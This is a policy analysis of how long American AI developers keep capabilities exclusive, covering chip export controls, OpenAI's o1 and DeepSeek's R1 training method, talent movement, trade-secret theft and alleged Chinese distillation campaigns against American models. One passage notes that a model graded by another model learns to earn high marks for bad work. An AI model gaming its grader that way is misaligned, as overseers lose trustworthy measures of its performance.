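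Much of the disagreement comes from judging the controls by different goals. Based on the record of general-purpose models since 2023, the controls did not deny China any level of AI capability for more than about 14 months. But they helped preserve a large American lead in total computing power, which RAND had argued was the real advantage. That lead limits how many excellent models China can develop at once, how many experiments its researchers can run, and how many users and agents it can serve, though it does not stop a Chinese company from training one such model.

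What remains in dispute is what China would have done without the controls, and nobody can observe that. Some evidence would still favour one side:

- **What Chinese companies buy when they can choose.** If Huawei's chips were good enough, companies would not pay extra for smuggled Nvidia chips or rent them in Malaysia. The H200s in Hong Kong look like a test of this but aren't a clean one, since the government withheld approval and the companies had placed the orders. A fall in the price of smuggled chips, at a time when supply was also falling, would be strong evidence that Chinese chips had become real substitutes.
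- **Where the best models are trained.** A Chinese model near the frontier, trained from start to finish on Chinese chips and released on schedule, would count heavily against the view that the controls bind. Repeated delays after a switch to Huawei hardware would support it.
- **Progress in similar goods with and without controls.** The Chinese company CXMT makes plenty of ordinary low-power memory but little HBM. If its HBM catches up as quickly as its ordinary memory did, the controls on HBM and its tools probably made little difference. The comparison is imperfect, because HBM is harder to make.

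The November 2026 rule is a further test because it cuts off rented chips that Chinese developers had relied on. If the controls constrain those developers, the lag should lengthen during 2027. But American companies are also restricting access to their models' outputs. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official told Reuters that Washington regards training on those outputs as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one of several factors. A longer lag could therefore come from either restriction. If the lag stays the same after both, the case that China depends on American chips will be much weaker.

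## Unpublished methods and scarce talent

A company with enough chips still has to know how to train a good model on them. Some of this knowledge is in papers, code and internal documents. The rest is in the heads of the people who did the work, and they take it with them when they change jobs. The knowledge can keep a capability exclusive only if the company guards its documents and keeps its staff, and nobody else comes up with the same methods.

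### Predictions about secret methods

OpenAI described GPT-2 and GPT-3 in enough detail for others to copy them. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. OpenAI did not predict how long the secret would last. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which had similar scores, nine months after the report, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after twelve. Both companies also needed time to gather chips and run the training, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from secrecy.

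Two months after GPT-4's release, a document arguing that such secrecy was pointless leaked from Google. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it, and Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and that its researchers regularly left for other companies, taking what they knew with them. Sernau also argued that language model research had become so cheap that outsiders could try more ideas than Google. The document predicted that open-source alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its approach, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

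Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, when outsiders tuned LLaMA into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. In one comparison, people preferred such a chatbot to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. These projects were good evidence that tuning had become cheap. But they all started from a model that Meta had paid to train, so they were weak evidence that outsiders could build the next GPT-4.

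Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took nearly the opposite view in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought open models were good because laboratories had published nearly everything until about two years earlier. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, so he expected American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default. If they could protect their secrets, he thought the advantage might be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, so keeping two years of improvements secret would be equivalent to having ten times the compute, and keeping four years secret to having a hundred times.

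Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to lose this advantage because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He still thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

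| Date | Prediction | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sernau: open models will overtake OpenAI's unless it changes its approach | None | Closed models stay ahead for years |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: without better security, key breakthroughs will leak to China | June 2026 | Security stays poor and China still lacks the methods |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: American laboratories that keep their secrets will be years ahead | None | A rival works out a well-kept method within months |

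Aschenbrenner's two predictions are hard to test together, because any short Chinese lag could be the result of a leak. A good test requires a method that its inventor kept secret and a rival that explained how it achieved similar results. The closest case is OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

### What OpenAI hid

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

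OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage, and warned some users who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access. It did not publish its training method, but it announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. Rivals could learn from this which approach to pursue and that it would work.

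DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's preview, it published R1's weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. On graduate-level science questions, R1 was slightly behind, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

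### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned only to predict text, and repeated the following steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming task.
2. Let it write 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
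3. Score every attempt with fixed rules. A program compares the final number with the correct one, or runs the code on test cases. Attempts that use the markers properly earn extra reward.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group.
5. Adjust the weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step gives attempt i an advantage

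Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r stands for the rewards of the 16 attempts. Suppose that four attempts are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model therefore has to be good enough to succeed sometimes.

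The fifth step must not change the model too much at once. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the updated model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability before the update. For each attempt, training maximises

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training does not reward making a good attempt more likely beyond that limit. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek calls the procedure Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an attempt is. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

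DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The revised paper reports a final AIME score of 77.9%, compared with 71% in the first version. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and began to include checking and backtracking, although nobody had shown it examples of either. However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

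The released R1 went through four more stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and trained on them along with other material such as ordinary writing. This training set had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for answers people would find helpful and harmless.

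These stages improved general usefulness far more than mathematics, where R1 finished only two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The simple loop, which was the part a rival most needed to find, produced the core of the reasoning ability.

### What DeepSeek rediscovered

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote a week after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is strong evidence because OpenAI had good reason to say otherwise. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have trained on it. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already working on related methods. On the same day as R1's release, Moonshot published a paper on a reasoning model trained in a similarly simple way.

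The discovery was not completely independent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add this text on purpose, but it may have helped the base model produce the occasional right answer that the method depends on.

Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI used the same algorithm, where it got its problems, or how it graded answers that no program can check. Before R1, many had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and could not make them work at scale, but that doesn't prove OpenAI couldn't. DeepSeek published neither its training problems nor its full training code, and Hugging Face started a public project that month to rebuild the missing parts.

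R1 also shows that secrets may last longer where reinforcement learning is difficult. It was hardly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, because the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Writing was difficult because no fixed rule can grade an essay, and when a second model does the grading, the model in training eventually learns to get high marks for bad work. Chinese models have since trailed furthest on long tasks, as in CAISI's test of rewriting programs. Unpublished methods may partly explain this, though shortages of compute and practice environments would have the same effect.

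R1 counts against Aschenbrenner's claim about guarded secrets. He had named reinforcement learning among the likely next breakthroughs, without which China would be "stuck at the data wall". Seven months later a Chinese company published a working method. His other prediction, about leaks, would be right if spies had supplied the method, but nobody has produced evidence of that. He neglects the possibility that a good laboratory will find the method by itself.

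The measured lags are also evidence against an advantage of 10 to 100 times. The formula used earlier for Chinese developers gave a lag of about seven and a half months with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods. If the Americans also had secret methods worth another factor of 10, the lag would be about 15 months, and if those methods were worth a factor of 100, it would be 22 months. Epoch AI's measured average is seven months. This doesn't show that secret methods are worthless, because the inputs are rough and training on American models' outputs shortens the lag. But it suggests that American companies have not had a lasting advantage of the size Aschenbrenner described.

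In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks a wider range of the essay's dated forecasts and finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. The government security crackdown that Aschenbrenner expected has mostly not happened.

Sernau was right that secrecy would not protect a method for long. But three and a half years later, open models have not eclipsed OpenAI's as Sernau predicted, and customers still pay for closed ones. Sernau gave no date, so the forecast could still come true. Sernau also advised Google to concentrate on small models because giant ones were slowing it down, and that advice has aged badly. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, about fifty times as many as the models Sernau admired.

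OpenAI also kept its lead. In December 2024, a month before R1, it announced o3, a stronger reasoning model that it said solved 96.7% of the same contest's problems. Hiding the method had given OpenAI perhaps four months as the only developer with a model at o1's level.

### How methods travel

Methods spread most easily through publication. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. Leading companies now publish much less, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other open-weight developers still describe their methods at length.

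Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper have left Google, most of them to start companies, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Some senior researchers have gone directly to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. California law makes it nearly impossible to stop an employee from joining a competitor. In Britain, according to Business Insider, Google DeepMind has held some staff to agreements that keep them from working for a rival for up to a year. A year is longer than most of the lags measured recently, so the wait can make their knowledge out of date.

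Epoch AI calls these flows spillovers and doubts that they favour companies with less compute. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but many more have moved from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot. Epoch AI notes that economists think spillovers matter a great deal, but doubts that even economists would expect spillovers to offset a tenfold difference in compute. OpenAI could read DeepSeek's paper on reasoning models the day it appeared, whereas DeepSeek had to work out how o1 worked from a few hints.

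The knowledge that something can be done also spreads, as it did from AlphaFold 2 to the team that built RoseTTAFold. No security measure will stop this once a product is on sale, so the only sure way to hide the knowledge is not to show the capability at all.

### The Linwei Ding case

Theft is the route that worries governments most, and the best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Ding joined Google in 2019 and began the thefts three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The indictment says that for about a year he pasted text from internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted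 of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages.

The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. This knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't show how to build a particular model. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned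 over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October. Ding is appealing.

Aschenbrenner cited Ding's arrest in 2024 as a sign that much more theft had probably gone undiscovered. The case supports the complaint about security, because an inept thief stole files undetected for a year from the company that Aschenbrenner thought might have the best protection. But it is poor evidence that theft closes gaps between countries. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that he never used, shared or tried to sell the files. No Chinese model is known to have benefited from them. Competent spies may have done better, but the public record would not show it.

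### Two discoveries at once

Laboratories often arrive at the same result separately, with no leak between them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Two cases from autumn 2026 stand out because AI models did much of the work.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true-or-false values satisfies a set of logical conditions that each involve three variables. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic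 also posted a refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), which dates the core algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic can't have worked from the published proof.

The other case concerns a secret that both companies want to keep. On 5 December, their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. But a hint had been public since the summer, when Anthropic announced that Claude could find flaws in cryptographic algorithms themselves, as well as mistakes programmers make when using them. According to Willison (2026), the announcement came in July, the targets were HAWK,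 a signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and neither result has any practical effect on today's systems. The announcement gave every laboratory a reason to look for such flaws, though OpenAI may not have needed one.

In both cases, complete secrecy would not have kept the result exclusive to one company. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have some of the strongest models and the most compute, and they hire from the same pool of people. Two discoveries by such similar companies are weak evidence of how soon a developer with a tenth of the resources would follow. R1 is better evidence of that, but it concerns only one fairly simple method.

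Anthropic, at least, acts as if its secrets are worth keeping. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, readers can't check the main findings for themselves.

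The redactions are consistent with the record of quick rediscovery, because a secret that lasts four months is still worth having if the company spends those months on the next advance. A series of such secrets can support a lead, even though no single one keeps a capability from rivals for long.

### Counting the people who matter

In 2017 many executives thought that AI would stay in few hands because so few people understood it. Estimates of how many did varied widely. In October, Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI services, told the New York Times that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. In December, Tencent's research institute counted about 300,000 researchers and practitioners. That summer, LinkedIn had found 1.9 million members with technical AI jobs or skills.

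The highest figure is about 190 times the lowest because the three companies measured different things. Element AI tried to count people who could devise new methods, by looking for doctorates and conference papers. Tencent included students and people in industry who applied known methods. LinkedIn relied on what its members wrote about themselves. Only Element AI's figure is relevant to who could build a frontier model, and it was the least stable. Element AI raised it to about 22,000 in early 2018, and a year later found some 36,000 self-described specialists. Part of the rise came from changes in the search, but the supply was also growing fast as salaries drew students into the field.

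MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker samples researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traces their degrees and employers to show where top AI researchers come from and where they work. It treats the sampled researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field because the conference accepts about that share of submissions.

| Share of the sampled researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
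|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In three years China went from training many researchers for American employers to employing a large share of them itself. The tracker probably overstates the shift because it counts only people who publish, and the leading American laboratories published less and less of their best work after 2022. An engineer who keeps a training run going on 100,000 chips may never appear in it.

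In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. So by the time of R1, China could staff a laboratory close to the frontier largely with people trained at home, and no American visa policy would have kept the knowledge from them. The R1 paper lists only 18 core contributors. If a breakthrough takes a few dozen excellent people, China is unlikely to run short just because it has fewer researchers to draw on than America.

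### Where researchers go and what they earn

The United States has kept most of its Chinese researchers. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading ones who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. But Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. In September 2025 the government put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. If fewer people arrive, the American advantage will shrink slowly, because it depends mostly on those already in the country.

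American AI companies still pay more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American companies pay about twice as much. In summer 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, offered some top researchers more than $100 million, and the New York Times reported one package of about $250 million over four years.

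Meta's spending on researchers is the closest thing to a test of whether talent is the bottleneck. The new team's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. Artificial Analysis ranked it a little behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. So a rich company could buy its way from well behind to near the front in under a year, and the rivals that lost the researchers stayed ahead. But Meta already had an enormous stock of chips, and a company with the same people and a tenth of the compute would have had a harder time.

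China's government seems to regard people as a chokepoint too. According to The Information, DeepSeek had some employees hand in their passports after the release of R1, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Such measures may keep knowledge in the country, but they also make Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers who could work elsewhere.

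### When AI does the research

The newest reason to doubt that talent will stay scarce is that AI now does part of the work of building AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributes around 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

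The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to measure and may still depend on a few people. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

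If AI can replace some researchers, a company short of talent can compensate with compute and a good enough model. This would help a rich newcomer, but it would help the leaders first, because they can use models they have not released. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. Lack of access to the best internal models would then partly replace lack of talent as a barrier.

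The measured lags would not show such a change immediately. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader doubles its pace today while the follower's pace stays the same. For the next six months the follower is still matching models from before the speed-up, so its lag stays at six months. After a year it reaches the level the leader reached after three months, so its lag is nine months. The figures for 2026 may therefore reflect little of an acceleration that METR observed only this autumn. If the follower can soon run equally good research models of its own, its pace will rise too and the lag will grow less.

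## Access to a rival's outputs and distillation

A company can guard its weights, methods and staff, but rivals can still get its model's answers by paying for access. Selling access to a closed model therefore depends on the rarely stated claim that a developer can sell the answers and keep the ability that produces them exclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic back this claim with terms of service that restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, as AsiaOne notes. The claim holds only if a rival can't use the answers in place of the compute, data and methods that went into the model. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is an attempt to use them that way.

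### Copying probabilities

A language model does not pick the next word directly. It gives a score z to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token v is

q(v) = e^(z(v)/τ) / Σ e^(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens u. The number τ, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that differences between unlikely tokens become easier to learn from.

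Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their version, a "student" model, usually a small one, learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher":

1. Give both models the same input.
2. Record the probabilities q that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, and the probabilities p that the student assigns.
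3. Calculate the mismatch, or loss, L = −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce L, and repeat with new inputs.

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. For example, after "The patient has a", the teacher might give "fever" 50%, "cough" 30%, "rash" 15% and everything else 5%. From this one position, the student learns which words are most likely, how much their probabilities differ, and that thousands of other words rarely fit.

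The small probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers can hold a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues used a teacher model's outputs to train a student model to read handwritten digits, without showing the student a single 3. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probability of a 3 that the teacher assigned to some of the other digits.

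### Copying text

The customer of a closed model sees only the tokens that the teacher chose. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss becomes

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over the positions t. This is the ordinary loss for training on any text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

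In the example, the student sees only the word "fever" and gets no information about the alternatives, such as coughs or rashes. To learn from samples alone that "rash" has a 15% chance, give or take a percentage point, it would need about 1,300 answers to the same prompt. On average, training on samples moves the student toward the same target as training on the full probabilities, but with more noise. Some services have shown the probabilities of a few leading candidates, but only someone with the teacher's weights can see the whole list.

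Text can make up for some of this if it includes the teacher's reasoning. A student trained only on the answer "42" gets one number to predict, while two pages of reasoning leading to 42 give it a thousand or more tokens, many of them steps in a method it can use on other problems. Researchers therefore treat answers, reasoning and probabilities as separate kinds of training signal, as *ReAD* (2026) does in its experiments. The distinction also explains why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but sold its answers.

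### Style without ability

The first cheap imitations of ChatGPT looked very good. In March 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by training Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, for under $600 in total. In the team's small blind test against that OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Later that month another academic group trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions and rated Vicuna's quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's.

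These chatbots persuaded Luke Sernau at Google that there was no moat. Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested the idea more strictly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT output. Human raters again liked the results, and judged about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more imitation data brought little or no improvement on tests of knowledge and programming, while a larger base model did help.

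The team's most useful result came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Their 13-billion-weight model answered 20% correctly before imitation training. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, it answered only 15% correctly. After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions instead, it answered 27% correctly, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. The broad training had taught the model to sound like ChatGPT, even on subjects it knew nothing about, but the narrower training had transferred much of ChatGPT's ability to answer this kind of question.

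### Reasoning transfers better

DeepSeek changed many researchers' minds in January 2025. Along with R1, it released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's own worked solutions, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares the ones built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with their teacher. The second column counts the weights a model uses for each token, which for R1 is a small part of the total:

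| Model | Active weights | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

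Even the smallest distilled model beat the 12% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics contest. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's solutions. It scored 47%, against 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of that size, distillation took less compute and gave better results than reinforcement learning alone.

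The smallest student in the table keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it keeps little of R1's lead over the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Contest mathematics and science questions also require facts and tricks, which a small network has less room to store. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

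A narrow gain turned out to need very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult problems from the 59,000 they had gathered, collected the reasoning that a Google Gemini model wrote for each, and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its score on AIME, a 30-problem contest, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they made it think for longer. The choice of problems plainly mattered more than the number. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer than the 50% from the selected 1,000, whereas training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%.

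Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025 with its data and code, is a broader test. Its developers used about 20 billion tokens of examples of the kind a stronger model can write. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

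A controlled experiment from May 2026 separates the value of reasoning from that of answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training data | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
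| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On school arithmetic, nearly all the benefit came from the reasoning. On the harder test, Gemini's reasoning added less than one point over the answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version. The starting score of under 1% is suspiciously low, since Meta reported 77.7% on GSM8K for its own tuned version of this model. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from learning to write out steps and finish in the expected form, which the model needed to do before its existing ability could show up in the score.

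The same point helps to reconcile the 2023 and 2025 results. Gudibande and colleagues' student models mostly started from LLaMA models that had seen fairly little mathematics, and even 150 million tokens of imitation data could not supply the knowledge they lacked. The Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and needed to learn to reason with it at greater length. Distillation seems to transfer methods much more easily than knowledge. DeepSeek also supplied far more material, about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, and had filtered out wrong solutions wherever it could check them. It tested the student models on the kind of problem they had been trained on, which is where Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked.

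### The campaigns that American companies allege

American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale. In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House committee on competition with China, quoted by The News, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave numbers for three companies. In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, and The Standard gives the count from that letter. The latest figures come from an Anthropic report of 10 September, summarised in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

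| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No count |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens |
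| 10 September | Anthropic | Five campaigns, the largest by Alibaba | Nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba |

The September totals may include exchanges that Anthropic had already reported, so adding the rows together could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic says the February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and focused on programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

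These are accusations by a competitor. SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a strong American response, describes the companies' counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic attributes its cases with high confidence and says other companies saw the same activity in some of them. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

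The accused companies have mostly kept silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters in February, and neither did Alibaba in June. None of the six named in September replied to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese government has responded instead. An embassy spokesman called the agencies' advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The commerce ministry said the American charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The companies' silence doesn't prove the accusations, but none has published an account of its training data that would settle the matter.

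The agencies went further than Anthropic. Caixin Global (2026) quotes them as judging distillation to be "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

Chinese documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in a report carried by AsiaOne. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and making 10,750 training examples for a large Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told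 Reuters that the attraction was that the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

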